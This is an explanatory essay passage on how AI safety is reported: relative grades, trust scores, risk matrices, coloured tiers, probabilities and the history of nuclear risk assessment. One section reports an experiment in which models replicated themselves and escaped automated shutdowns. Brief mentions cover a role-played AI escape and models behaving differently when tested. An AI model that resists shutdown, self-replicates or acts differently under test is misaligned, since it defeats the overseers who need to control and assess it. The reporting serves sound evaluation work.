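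Most of these grades depend on other models. MLCommons builds a reference system from the two safest in a group of smaller models with publicly available weights. It then grades a chatbot by comparing its share of unacceptable answers with the reference system's. Up to half the reference rate is Very Good, up to 1.5 times is Good, up to three times is Fair, and anything higher is Poor. Only Excellent has a fixed limit, at less than 0.1% unacceptable answers.

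The running example's rate of 0.3% therefore has no grade of its own below Excellent:

| Rate for the reference system | Grade for a chatbot with 0.3% |
|---|---|
| 1% | Very Good |
| 0.4% | Good |
| 0.15% | Fair |
| 0.09% | Poor |

If smaller models become safer, a chatbot can drop from Very Good to Fair without giving any more harmful answers. This may be what a buyer wants, because a relative grade shows whether a product has kept up with its competitors. A regulator who needs to know whether the risk is acceptable would do better to ask for the rate of harmful answers. In AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024), Peter Mattson, one of the project's chairs, says the grades are something "a nonexpert can actually understand". The article also reports that the grades are relative, but a non-expert can't tell that from the word "Good".

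### A trust score from expert ratings

The FRIES Trust Score (fairness, robustness, integrity, explainability and safety) turns personal judgements into a number with two decimal places. Rutinowski, Klüttermann and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Trust*, adapted it from a method engineers use to rank possible faults in a product. An assessor picks one to three risks for each aspect, then rates how likely each risk is, how serious it would be and how likely someone is to detect it. The scale runs from 0 to 10, with 10 the most reassuring. Each risk's score is the cube root of the three ratings multiplied together. The assessor averages these scores within each aspect, then takes a weighted average of the five aspects.

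*The FRIES Trust Score*, an article from the Lamarr Institute, applies its score to a system that selects job applicants. It gives biased decisions ratings of 9, 5 and 8, and the fairness score is the cube root of their product, 7.1. The article gives a total of 6.24 but doesn't state the weights. Equal weights would produce 6.14. Giving one aspect 60% of the weight and the others 10% each would produce a total from about 5.7 to 6.6, depending on which aspect gets the 60%.

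The scores have more decimal places than the ratings justify. On the printed scale, 4, 5 and 6 share the same verbal description, so two assessors who choose the same descriptions for all three questions could still give the same risk a 4 and a 6. Ten machine-learning researchers tried the method on three models and three data sets, and reported that ratings in the middle of the scale were ambiguous. One data set, which its creators had since withdrawn, contained footage of people recorded on a university campus without their knowledge. Its average was 3.12, but two of the ten researchers gave it a 5. For one image-recognition model, the safety ratings covered nearly the whole scale.

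Rutinowski and colleagues also wanted a veto, writing that a zero for any aspect means nobody should trust the system at all. But their printed algorithm sets only that aspect to zero, so with equal weights a system with four perfect aspects and one intolerable one would score 8 out of 10.

"Safety" here means protecting data and model parameters from unauthorised access. In AILuminate it means resisting harmful requests, and in the AI Safety Index it also covers corporate governance and whistleblowing. A single safety or trust score could measure any of these.

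### Why a number can outweigh the words beside it

All four projects publish written limitations, but readers may give them too little weight. In *Does counting change what counts?*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) report 21 preregistered experiments with more than 23,000 participants, in which people favoured whichever option did better on the attribute stated as a number. They call this quantification fixation.

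In a typical experiment, participants chose between the same two hotels, one better rated and the other cheaper. Half the participants saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols, and the other half saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as stars. In the first group, 51.6% chose the better-rated hotel, compared with 33.0% in the second. In the table, h is a standard measure of the gap between two percentages. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

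| Option | Chosen when its strong point was a number | Chosen when its weak point was a number | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better-rated, more expensive hotel | 51.6% | 33.0% | 0.379 |
| Intern better at management, worse at calculus | 83.8% | 68.9% | 0.355 |
| Conference site with better connections, less sustainable | 78.0% | 60.8% | 0.377 |
| Worker better at a maths game, worse at an angles game | 66.5% | 54.5% | 0.245 |
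| Charity with better finances, worse culture | 56.0% | 25.9% | 0.623 |

The intern experiment most closely resembles AI safety grading. The grade in one subject appeared as a letter and the other as a range such as 93–97%, and the range had more influence even though both formats are familiar. The effect persisted in the conference experiment, where participants could see which number each word corresponded to. In the experiments in the last two rows, people who hired a worker earned a real-money bonus based on the worker's score in a third game. Maths scores predicted that score better than angles scores did, and people earned 6% less when the angles score was the one shown as a number.

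In another experiment, participants chose which of two employees to promote, one more likely to advance and the other more likely to stay. Each chance was given either as a number or in words. Participants chose the employee more likely to advance 27.9% of the time when both chances were numbers and 32.7% when both were in words, which is not a significant difference. They chose that employee 44.2% of the time when only the chance of advancing was a number, and 21.8% when only the chance of staying was a number.

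Chang and colleagues attribute much of the effect to ease of comparison, since people can see at once how much larger 75 is than 25. To test this, they replaced scores of 75/100 and 25/100 with the equivalent but awkward 51/68 and 23/92. Quantifying a park project's benefits instead of its efficiency raised support for the more beneficial project by about 9 percentage points with the easy numbers, but lowered it by about 6 with the awkward ones. The effect was larger among people who described themselves as comfortable with numbers, but actual skill with numbers made no significant difference.

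An official might compare two models. One scores 74, with a note that its developer ran the tests, and the other scores 68, with a note that an independent laboratory ran them. The official can see the six-point difference immediately but has to work out how much the independent testing matters. The experiments suggest that the official will give the six points too much weight. They also suggest presenting the caveat in a form as easy to compare as the score. For example, two uncertainty intervals side by side should work better than two paragraphs about uncertainty.

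This is an extrapolation, because the participants were mainly online volunteers choosing between hotels, charities and the like, and none had to assess a safety claim. The experiments also measured choices, and Chang and colleagues leave open whether people find numbers more trustworthy. A caveat differs from a second attribute because it is a reason to doubt the score itself, and an official who understood this might discount the score heavily. But people with technical degrees were harder to fool with nonsense equations, and expertise may offer less protection here, because a regulator's statisticians are probably very comfortable with numbers.

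### The case for a single score

To approve or reject a model, a regulator must combine all the evidence into one decision. A published formula combines it the same way for every company and gives outsiders something specific to challenge. Most of the faults described above were found because the index makers published their methods and partial results.

Single scores also attract attention. The Future of Life Institute wants its index to make companies comparable and create "reputational pressure" to raise standards. News outlets have covered every edition, and few would have reported 37 separate indicators. It is less clear whether the pressure works. Of the eight companies in both the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, only Meta improved its score, and the institute found that four leading companies had weakened earlier promises to pause development. Companies might have done worse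 without the index, but there is no sign in the scores that it has raised standards across the industry.

Quantification fixation is itself an argument for putting safety into numbers. Developers already advertise capability in benchmark points. If safety appears only in words, or even as a letter, buyers may give it too little weight beside a capability score of 65. They would weigh the two more equally if safety had a score on a similar scale.

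A table of sub-scores can restore much of the lost detail. In the AI Safety Index, Anthropic's overall grade of C+ is listed with a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety. Because the sub-scores are also letters, readers can compare them as easily as the overall grades, which they can't do with a paragraph of limitations. The table can't undo the choice of tests and scales, but it lets readers with different priorities apply their own weights.

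A regulator that has the sub-scores can also make consistent decisions without the total. It could require a minimum grade in every domain, so that openness cannot compensate for the lack of a plan to keep control of a dangerous system. If the minimum were a C, none of the nine companies would pass, because the highest grade for existential safety is a D+.

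## Traffic lights, tiers and risk matrices

A regulator that required at least a C in every domain would use the grades as tiers. A tier is a category that determines what happens next. For example, a model in one tier can go on the market, while a model in the tier above needs stronger safeguards first. Coloured lights often work the same way.

### What a threshold hides

To turn a measurement into a colour, someone sets thresholds and reports which band the result falls in instead of the number. Suppose the index maker in the running example gives a green light below 0.5% harmful answers, yellow from 0.5% to just under 2%, and red at 2% or above. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the light changes from green to yellow when harmful answers rise from four to five, then stays yellow through nineteen.

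The developer whose model gave 3 harmful answers gets a green light, which doesn't show that the 95% interval crosses the limit. Even if the true rate is 0.3%, repeating the test with new prompts would give a yellow light about 18% of the time. A model with a true rate of exactly 0.5% would get the same green light in 44% of tests, and the chance would rise to 82% if its developer could run the test three times and submit the best result.

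### Cox's analysis of risk matrices

A risk matrix, one of the formats that the EU's code of practice accepts, is a grid with the judged likelihood of a harm on one axis and its judged severity on the other. Each cell has a colour. Each axis typically has three to eight bands, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*. In the oil industry, green usually means acceptable, yellow means "monitor, reduce if possible", and red means that the risk must be reduced, according to JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine.

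Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, pointed out that little rigorous research had checked whether matrices improve decisions, and analysed their mathematics instead. He judged them by expected loss, the probability of a harm multiplied by the size of the loss. The simplest case is a two-by-two matrix that measures probability and loss from 0 to 1 and divides each axis at 0.5. A hazard is rated low if both values are below 0.5, high if both are above it, and medium otherwise.

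| Hazard | Probability | Loss | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.2401 | Low |
| B | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.0051 | Medium |
| C | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | Low |

Hazards A and C get the same rating, although A's expected loss is 2,401 times as large as C's. Cox calls this range compression. The matrix also ranks B above A, although A's expected loss is about 47 times as large as B's. An organisation that worked through its hazards from the highest rating down would deal with B first.

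Such a matrix can guarantee a correct ranking only when one hazard is rated low and the other high, because expected losses in the medium cells overlap with those in both the low and high cells. If probability and loss are independent and evenly spread, only one pair of hazards in eight meets that condition.

Risk matrices do worse when severe harms tend to be unlikely and mild ones common. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's argument, notes that this pattern is quite common and that a random ranking can then beat the matrix. Suppose that the probability and the loss of every hazard add up to 0.75. A hazard with a probability of 0.4 and a loss of 0.35 is rated low and has an expected loss of 0.14. A hazard with a probability of 0.6 and a loss of 0.15 is rated medium, but its expected loss is only 0.09. Every medium hazard in this example has a smaller expected loss than every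 low one, so the matrix always ranks such pairs wrongly, while a random ranking would be right half the time. AI risks plausibly follow a similar pattern, since chatbots insult people far more often than they help someone make a weapon.

Cox set three conditions for a sensible matrix. First, every hazard in a red cell must have a larger expected loss than every hazard in a green cell, a condition he calls weak consistency. Second, a small increase in probability and loss must not move a hazard straight from green to red. Third, equal risks must have the same colour as far as possible.

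These conditions rule out many familiar designs. For example, no cell in the lowest-probability column can be red, because that column includes probabilities close to zero, where even the worst loss has a tiny expected value. In a three-by-three matrix with equal bands, the lowest row and column must both be green, and only the cell for high probability and high loss can be red. The matrix then has no reversals between green and red, but a one-in-three chance of the worst possible loss is green. A company worried about rare catastrophes would need much narrower bands at the low end of the probability scale.

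JPT reports that most of the papers in its review had risk matrices with inconsistently coloured cells, and that some red cells represented less risk than some yellow ones.

Some organisations number the bands on each axis from 1 to 5 and multiply the two numbers, which creates another error if the bands widen at higher levels. If each step up either axis represents a fivefold increase, a hazard at level 5 for likelihood and level 1 for impact is 625 times the smallest risk on the grid, while one at levels 3 and 2 is 125 times the smallest. But the first scores 5 and the second scores 6, so the smaller risk is ranked higher.

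Expected loss may not be the right measure, because a regulator may reasonably care more about one disaster with a million victims than about a million accidents with one victim each. That would justify rating some severe hazards above more probable ones with the same expected loss. It wouldn't justify ranking B above A, because B's loss is trivial and its probability is hardly any higher.

Matrices remain popular despite these faults. According to *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), people favour them especially when they have little or no data. Talbot (2018) accepts that matrices have many limitations but finds that they keep workshops on track and get timely results. These are good reasons to use a matrix in a meeting where experts can explain their placements, but weaker reasons to send one to a regulator who wasn't there.

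### Green, yellow and red zones for AI models

AI laboratories face a similar shortage of data about catastrophic risks, and some also use colours. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) proposed a "yellow line" as an early warning before a model reaches the "red line" of unacceptable risk. Models below the yellow line would need only basic testing. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI built a framework around the two lines in July 2025 and hoped developers would adopt it.

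Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assigns an action to each risk zone. Developers can deploy a green model routinely if they keep monitoring it. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model is red, developers must suspend development, deployment or both until they have reduced the risk.

The laboratory tested 18 models from seven companies and found none in the red zone. All were green for cyber-attacks and uncontrolled AI research. Most were green for deception and self-replication, though several reasoning models were yellow. Most were yellow for persuasion and manipulation. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory could not rule out that most models were yellow. This result is more informative than a colour would have been, because it shows that the evidence was insufficient.

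Shanghai AI Laboratory didn't develop any of the 18 models, so it had less reason to favour them than their own developers would. But it helped write the framework, ran the tests and placed the models in the zones. Some of those placements required a good deal of judgement. For example, one red line for biological risk is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", but the framework prescribes evaluations with public benchmarks of biological knowledge and laboratory skills, and scores on those benchmarks can't show by themselves that a barrier has fallen.

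Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the laboratory's tests in February in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* describes this version, F1.5, as an incremental update. One new experiment shows how much information a single zone for self-replication can leave out. Each model ran a service on a cluster of computers and was told to keep it available while an automated process kept shutting down copies of it. The researchers recorded whether the model launched another copy, whether it escaped the shutdowns by setting up a separate deployment, and whether it exceeded three copies.

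| Model | Launched a copy | Escaped | Exceeded three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Of the four models, Claude launched copies least often but escaped most often. Gemini did nearly the opposite, and Liu and colleagues considered its behaviour particularly dangerous because it used up resources aggressively. Rating each model with a single colour requires deciding which behaviour matters more. The rates are also uncertain. They are all multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten runs per model. With ten runs, an observed escape rate of 70% has a 95% confidence interval from about 35% to 93%, and an observed rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 31%.

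### Capability tiers in company frameworks

Most leading AI developers have written safety frameworks with their own tiers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve such companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. According to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), test results that suggest an unacceptable risk usually count as crossing a red line in these frameworks, and the developer must then stop and make the system safe before proceeding.

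*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) contrasts these frameworks with the EU AI Act. The companies sort models mainly by capability, whereas the Act sorts applications by risk. The difference affects what a regulator can learn from a tier. A highly capable model may be reasonably safe to release if its safeguards work, and a model in a low tier can still give harmful answers every day. A claim that a model is below the threshold therefore needs evidence about what the model can do, while a claim that it is above the threshold but adequately protected needs evidence about the safeguards.

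Under the 2025 versions of the main frameworks, developers assigned their own models to risk tiers. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group reviewed the test results and advised on whether a model had reached "High" or "Critical" capability, and the company's leadership decided. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a responsible scaling officer decided. Both companies used outside testers for some of the evidence, but the testers did not choose the tier. Companies also help write shared frameworks. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) covers models that anyone can download, and three of its eight contributors work for Z.AI, a Chinese developer.

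A developer that chooses its own tier has an incentive to choose a low one, but companies have sometimes chosen a high one as a precaution. In 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" for biological risk, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent had reached that level. Anthropic did something similar for Claude Opus 4. A high tier can therefore mean either that the developer measured a capability or that it was unsure whether the model had it, and readers need the accompanying report to know which.

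### Experiments with matrices

*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments, neither about AI, with UK adults chosen to match the population by age and sex. Participants saw hypothetical flood risks in either a matrix or a short text, then answered questions such as which of two risks had fallen more.

In the first experiment, with 1,426 people, those who read the standard matrix averaged 7.6 correct answers out of 18 and those who read text averaged 7.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who read a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the high-risk corner averaged 7.8, a small but statistically significant improvement over text.

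The labels had a much larger effect in the second experiment, which had 1,273 participants. Each level stood for a likelihood or impact five times as great as the one before. Half the participants saw the levels labelled 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the other half saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. Average scores were 7.6 with the first set of labels and 10.4 with the second. Everyone had read that the levels rose fivefold, but participants with the plain labels often failed to use this information. The improvement remained substantial on questions that people could not answer by reading the ratio from the labels.

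The participants did not reliably prefer the format that helped them most. Overall, 42% preferred the plain labels, 35% preferred the fivefold labels, and the rest had no preference. An AI company that chose a format by asking readers which they liked could easily pick the less helpful one.

The experiments measured understanding, not trust in whoever had assessed the risks. They are still relevant to AI tiers, because a reader who sees "moderate", "high" and "critical" may assume equal steps when the developer means each tier to be many times riskier than the last. Training in science may not prevent this mistake. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey of professional ecologists in which 93% correctly interpreted graphs with ordinary scales, but only 56% did so when both axes were logarithmic.

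### Experiments with colours

Sutherland and colleagues studied colour separately from those experiments, which did not vary it. A leaflet from Cambridge's Winton Centre, where they worked, reports that coloured cells biased people towards reducing a risk enough to change its colour. People who were good with numbers showed the bias most. The leaflet recommends avoiding colour in matrices meant "to inform, rather than to persuade". It summarises research that was still under review at the time.

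In the running example, this bias could lead a developer to choose the less useful fix. The developer can either cut one kind of harmful answer from 6% to 3% or cut another from 0.6% to 0.4%. The first change prevents 30 harmful answers per 1,000 prompts but leaves the light red, while the second prevents 2 and turns a yellow light green. If the harms are equally serious and the prompts equally common, the first change is far better, even though the second looks better on a dashboard.

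There is much more evidence on packaged-food labels. Traffic-light labels show whether a product is high, medium or low in fat, sugar or salt. *Impact of color-coded and warning nutrition labelling schemes* reviewed 156 studies, 101 of them randomised, and combined the results of 134. Traffic lights multiplied the odds of choosing a healthier product by 1.5 (95% interval 1.2 to 1.87). If 40% of shoppers would have chosen the healthier product without a label, traffic lights would raise that share to 50%. Warnings about specific nutrients multiplied the odds by 3.61, which would raise the same 40% to about 71%.

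*Reds are more important than greens* (Scarborough, Matthews and colleagues, 2015) found in a choice experiment that red lights influenced UK supermarket shoppers' decisions more than green ones. *Traffic-light labels could reduce population intakes of calories* cites studies of actual purchases in which shoppers also responded mainly by avoiding red. If buyers of AI systems behave similarly, a developer would gain more by moving a model from red to yellow than from yellow to green. The labels' effect on purchases is less certain than their effect on knowledge. *Beyond Healthiness* notes that traffic lights help people judge how healthy a food is, but that some studies found no change in sales or consumption.

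Food labels have advantages that AI ratings lack. A laboratory can measure the salt in a soup, and the thresholds are the same for every manufacturer. The British label also prints the grams beside the colour, so a shopper who distrusts the colour can use the number. The success of such labels is therefore evidence for adding colours to a sound measurement, but little evidence for using colours in place of one.

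Visual displays can also make people respond less strongly. *Transparent Risks* describes three experiments in which participants read about a wildfire risk or saw the same risk on a map. In all three, more participants chose to evacuate after reading about the risk than after seeing the map. A regulator might react less to a yellow square than to a sentence describing the danger, although the participants in these experiments were not judging technical claims.

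### The American terrorism alerts

In March 2002 the United States government introduced the Homeland Security Advisory System, a colour scale for terrorism with five levels from green (low) to red (severe). It later abandoned the system. Critics attacked it almost at once, according to Defense Media Network's *A New Code*. The levels had no clearly defined criteria and no expiry dates, according to Truthdig's *Homeland Security to Retire Color Coded Terror Alert System*.

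By April 2011, the alert had been orange for aviation and yellow for the rest of the country for nearly five years. Janet Napolitano, the homeland security secretary, said it had "faded in utility, except for late-night comics" (The Washington Times (2011)). Because the alert hadn't changed, people couldn't use it to decide when to be more careful, and without criteria they couldn't judge whether it should have changed.

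Napolitano replaced the colours with two kinds of alert, "elevated" and "imminent". The White House's *The New National Terrorism Advisory System* (2011) promised more detailed and complete information. The new system still had tiers, but each alert came with a reason and expired on a set date unless officials renewed it. An AI developer could likewise give each green rating an expiry date, since a rating from before an update may no longer describe the model.

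### When a tier works better than a number

The main argument for a tier is that, unlike a harmful-answer rate of 0.3%, it can indicate what to do. If a company has promised to suspend deployment of any red model, an employee or a regulator can check whether it did. A tier is also quick to read, and "yellow" doesn't suggest the precision of a score such as 61.3.

Unlike a pass-or-fail limit, the yellow zone can also allow for measurement error. Suppose 0.5% is the highest acceptable rate of harmful answers. If the index maker moves the start of yellow down to 0.1%, a model gets a green light in a test of 1,000 prompts only if it gives no harmful answers. A model with a true rate of 0.5% would then get a green light 0.7% of the time instead of 44%. In this example, the result is the same as under the rule that lets a model pass only if its whole interval is below the limit. The drawback is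 more false alarms, since a model with a true rate of 0.1% would get a yellow light 63% of the time. That is tolerable if yellow leads to a larger test, but a serious problem if it keeps a useful model off the market for a year.

These advantages depend on who controls the thresholds. A company that sets them after seeing the results can put its model in whichever tier it likes, and a company that can change what each tier requires has promised very little. A vaguely defined tier also hides the judgement behind a placement more than it avoids false precision. The case for tiers is strongest when a developer publishes the thresholds and required actions before testing, and someone outside the company checks the placement.

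It is harder to decide how strictly people should follow the colours. *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards* advises safety teams to treat red and green as aids to a decision, though organisations often state them as fixed rules. That suits a factory where the people deciding know the hazard and can examine it again. An AI developer under commercial pressure could use the same flexibility to release a model rated red. For such a developer, it would be safer to make red an automatic stop that only an outside body can lift, and to leave room for judgement in the yellow zone. Whoever makes that judgement needs the count, the interval and the test conditions as well as the colour.

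## Probabilities, percentages and stated uncertainty

Anyone who asks for the evidence behind a coloured light is likely to get a percentage or a probability. Both carry more information than a colour, but similar numbers can come from very different sources. "A 5% risk" might mean that something went wrong in 5 of 100 tests, that a calculation produced 5%, or that an expert estimated the risk at about 5%.

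### Frequencies, model outputs and beliefs

An observed frequency is the number of times something happened divided by the number of times it could have happened. In Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet escaped automated shutdowns in 70% of runs. Anyone with the same set-up could repeat the runs to check the rate.

A model output comes from a calculation, so it depends on assumptions as well as data. The paper that named the Compton constant estimated that a chain of AI supervisors would succeed 9.4% of the time in a role-played escape. It extrapolated this figure from contests between existing models, and nobody ran such a chain.

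A degree of belief is how strongly someone expects an event. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. This 5% didn't come from repeated trials and can't be checked with them, though researchers can check how often a person's forecasts come true in general.

Ranges can also have different origins. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an evaluator who puts the chance that a model produces inaccurate information at between 25% and 50%, meaning that the evaluator considers it at least as likely as two heads in two coin tosses and at most as likely as one head in a single toss. This range looks like the 95% interval of 0.06% to 0.87% in the running example, but it describes what the evaluator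 believes, and a larger sample of prompts might not narrow it. Readers often get no range at all. In the research on bias in AI hiring tools that Wilson and colleagues reviewed, 75% of results had no estimate of variability.

Safety analysts often ask several experts for their beliefs and combine the answers by a formal method. Rae and Alexander point out in *Forecasts or fortune-telling* that each step increases people's confidence in the analysis, and they question whether that confidence is justified.

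A single safety number can mix all three kinds. Suppose tests show that 0.3% of answers to dangerous requests are harmful, a model of user behaviour predicts 10,000 such requests a year, and an expert guesses that one harmful answer in 1,000 would lead to an actual attack. The developer would then expect 30 harmful answers and 0.03 attacks a year, which is about a 3% chance of an attack. If the expert's guess could be ten times too high or too low, the chance could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 26%. Testing a hundred times as many prompts would barely change that range, because it comes from uncertainty in the expert's guess.

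### How wording and time span change the impression

"0.3% harmful" and "99.7% safe" describe the same count. The best-known experiment on this kind of rewording is reported in *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies* (1982), in which Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked patients, doctors and graduate students to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some read how many of 100 patients survive each treatment, for instance that 90 live through surgery, while others read how many die. Radiation carried no immediate risk of death, and 18% of those who read survival figures chose it, compared with 44% of those who read death figures. The wording affected doctors about as much as patients.

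Responding to such wording can be rational. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argue in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006) that speakers choose their words for a reason, so listeners can learn something from the choice. If a developer switches from "99.7% safe" to "0.3% harmful", a reader might reasonably infer that the developer now considers the failures important. But a developer that knows this can choose its wording to influence what readers infer.

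Frequencies can alarm people more than equivalent percentages do. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication* (2000), Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether they would discharge a patient. When told that 20 of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, 41% refused, compared with 21% when told that similar patients had a 20% chance of doing so. The frequency probably made them picture actual violent patients. Similarly, "3 in 1,000" may sound worse than "0.3%", even to specialists.

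Large numerators can mislead in a similar way. In an experiment by Kimihiko Yamagishi (1997), people rated cancer as riskier when they read that it kills 1,286 people in 10,000 than when they read that it kills 24.14 in 100, which is nearly twice the rate. A developer who reports 30 harmful answers in 10,000 tests might therefore worry readers more than one who reports 3 in 1,000, although the rate is the same and the larger test gives better evidence of it.

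The time span matters as much as the wording. If each answer has an independent 0.3% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer grows quickly:

| Number of answers | Chance of at least one harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 3% |
| 100 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 95% |

The last figure is 1 − 0.997^1,000. If failures cluster, it is far too high for a typical user. In the extreme case, 3 users in 1,000 might get only harmful answers and everyone else none. The average rate would still be 0.3%, but each user's chance of ever seeing a harmful answer would also be 0.3%, however many questions they asked.

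In the 1970s, Slovic and other colleagues tested whether stating a risk over a longer time span changed attitudes to seat belts. A driver's chance of dying was about one in 3.5 million on a single car trip, but about 1% over 40,000 trips, roughly a lifetime of driving. People who considered the lifetime risk were more favourable to seat belts than those who considered the risk of one trip.

The right time span depends on the decision. Someone with a single question can use the risk per answer, while a regulator deciding whether to allow a service needs the expected number of harmful answers across all its users. A developer can easily report both figures, which makes it harder to sway readers with either one alone.

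### How little a clean record can prove

Some AI safety claims concern much smaller probabilities, such as less than one in a million. Testing can support them only if the tests are very large. If the true rate of failure is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would still occur 5% of the time:

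(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

| Claim about the failure rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| Below 1% | 300 |
| Below 0.1% | 3,000 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |

A developer that found no harmful answers in 1,000 prompts could therefore claim only that the rate is below 0.3%. This bound is one-sided, and a two-sided 95% interval would reach 0.37%. One failure among the three million trials would raise the bound to about 1.6 in a million, and the developer would need roughly 4.7 million trials to support the original claim.

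A large company can test three million short prompts if it grades the answers automatically. But if the grader misses half of all harmful answers, a record with none flagged supports only half as strong a claim. Running this many long tasks is harder. If an AI agent needs an hour per task, 1,000 copies working in parallel would take about four months to complete three million tasks.

The trials would also have to be independent, which is doubtful for AI. Testers often create large sets of prompts by varying a smaller set. If a developer made 1,000 versions of each of 3,000 requests, and the model treated all versions of a request alike, the three million trials would provide only as much evidence as 3,000 independent ones. The bound would then be one in 1,000 instead of one in a million.

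Conditions also change after the test, because developers update models and connect them to new tools. A model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it. Attackers choose prompts deliberately rather than at random. Once somebody finds a prompt that defeats the safeguards and posts it online, a failure that occurred on one in a million test prompts can become nearly certain for anyone who copies the prompt.

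A developer can save trials by testing safeguards separately. Suppose one filter checks requests and another checks answers, and each misses one dangerous case in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both filters fail together one time in a million, and only about 3,000 trials without a miss are needed to support the figure for each filter. But suppose 1% of each filter's misses have a cause that also defeats the other, such as a shared gap in training data. The combined failure rate is then about 11 in a million. Small tests of each filter alone could not reveal this higher rate.

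### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear regulators met the same problem half a century ago. The staff of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) informally aimed for no more than a one-in-a-million chance of a major accident per reactor per year. Showing this from experience alone would take three million accident-free reactor-years, or 3,000 years for a fleet of 1,000 reactors. Calculated estimates differed widely, and an AEC adviser, Stephen Hanauer, complained of "fake probabilities". *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes a dispute over the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down after a routine disturbance. The manufacturer General Electric put it at less than one in 400 trillion, while independent experts put it between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

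In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate the overall risk. His team drew fault trees, diagrams that trace the failure of a system back to failures of its pumps, valves and power supplies. Analysts multiply the probabilities of failures that must happen together, assuming the failures are independent, and add up the probabilities of the different routes to an accident. Rasmussen warned in advance of a "significant lack of precision". The AEC wanted numbers anyway, partly because its existing reports described terrible accidents without showing how unlikely they were.

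The public heard little about imprecision when the study came out in October 1975. By then a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), had taken over regulation. The NRC said in its press release that someone living near a nuclear plant had a one in five billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident, and its chairman called the study "objective and meaningful".

After complaints from Congressman Morris Udall, especially about the executive summary, the NRC asked seven experts led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) reported in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that they could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low. They were certain that its margins of error were too narrow, but could not say by how much. They blamed limited data, poor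 statistics and the difficulty of quantifying common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safeguards at once. They found the calculations so hard to follow that outsiders could barely check them.

Lewis and colleagues nevertheless considered the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that it could ever establish, with high confidence, a much lower probability of a meltdown than experience alone could. The group also criticised the executive summary, the part that the public and policy makers read most, for not sufficiently emphasising the uncertainties or describing the full consequences of an accident.

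In January 1979 the NRC (1979) accepted these findings, but it did not reject the whole study.

| Withdrawn or restricted | Kept |
|---|---|
| Any endorsement of the executive summary | Support for wider use of probabilistic risk assessment |
| Reliance on the study's figure for the overall risk of an accident | Use of the study's parts where the data were adequate |
| Use of its event probabilities as the main basis for a regulatory decision | Use of those probabilities to compare designs, with the criticisms in mind |

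The NRC also told its staff to send out the study only with the Lewis report and the new policy statement. Anyone who compared nuclear risks with other risks had to mention the wide uncertainty.

The numbers seem to have affected officials' writing more than their decisions. The NRC (1979) surveyed its own staff and found many documents that mentioned the study but few cases where it had played a substantive role in licensing. Only three of those cases needed another look. But most of the correspondence did not state the uncertainties properly. The survey relied on officials' own accounts of their work, and at least one staff member argued that the study had contributed to faulty decisions.

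Withdrawing the number created a different misunderstanding. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television programme *Nuclear Reactors*, broadcast that month, described the government as having to rethink how safe nuclear power was. The Lewis group had found only that nobody knew the risk as precisely as the study implied, not that reactors were more dangerous than it claimed.

Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a small loss of coolant and several operator errors. The study had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this. According to Wellock, the accident helped vindicate the study, which engineers now regard as the founding work of probabilistic risk assessment. The study's account of how accidents could happen was more reliable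 than its estimate of the total risk.

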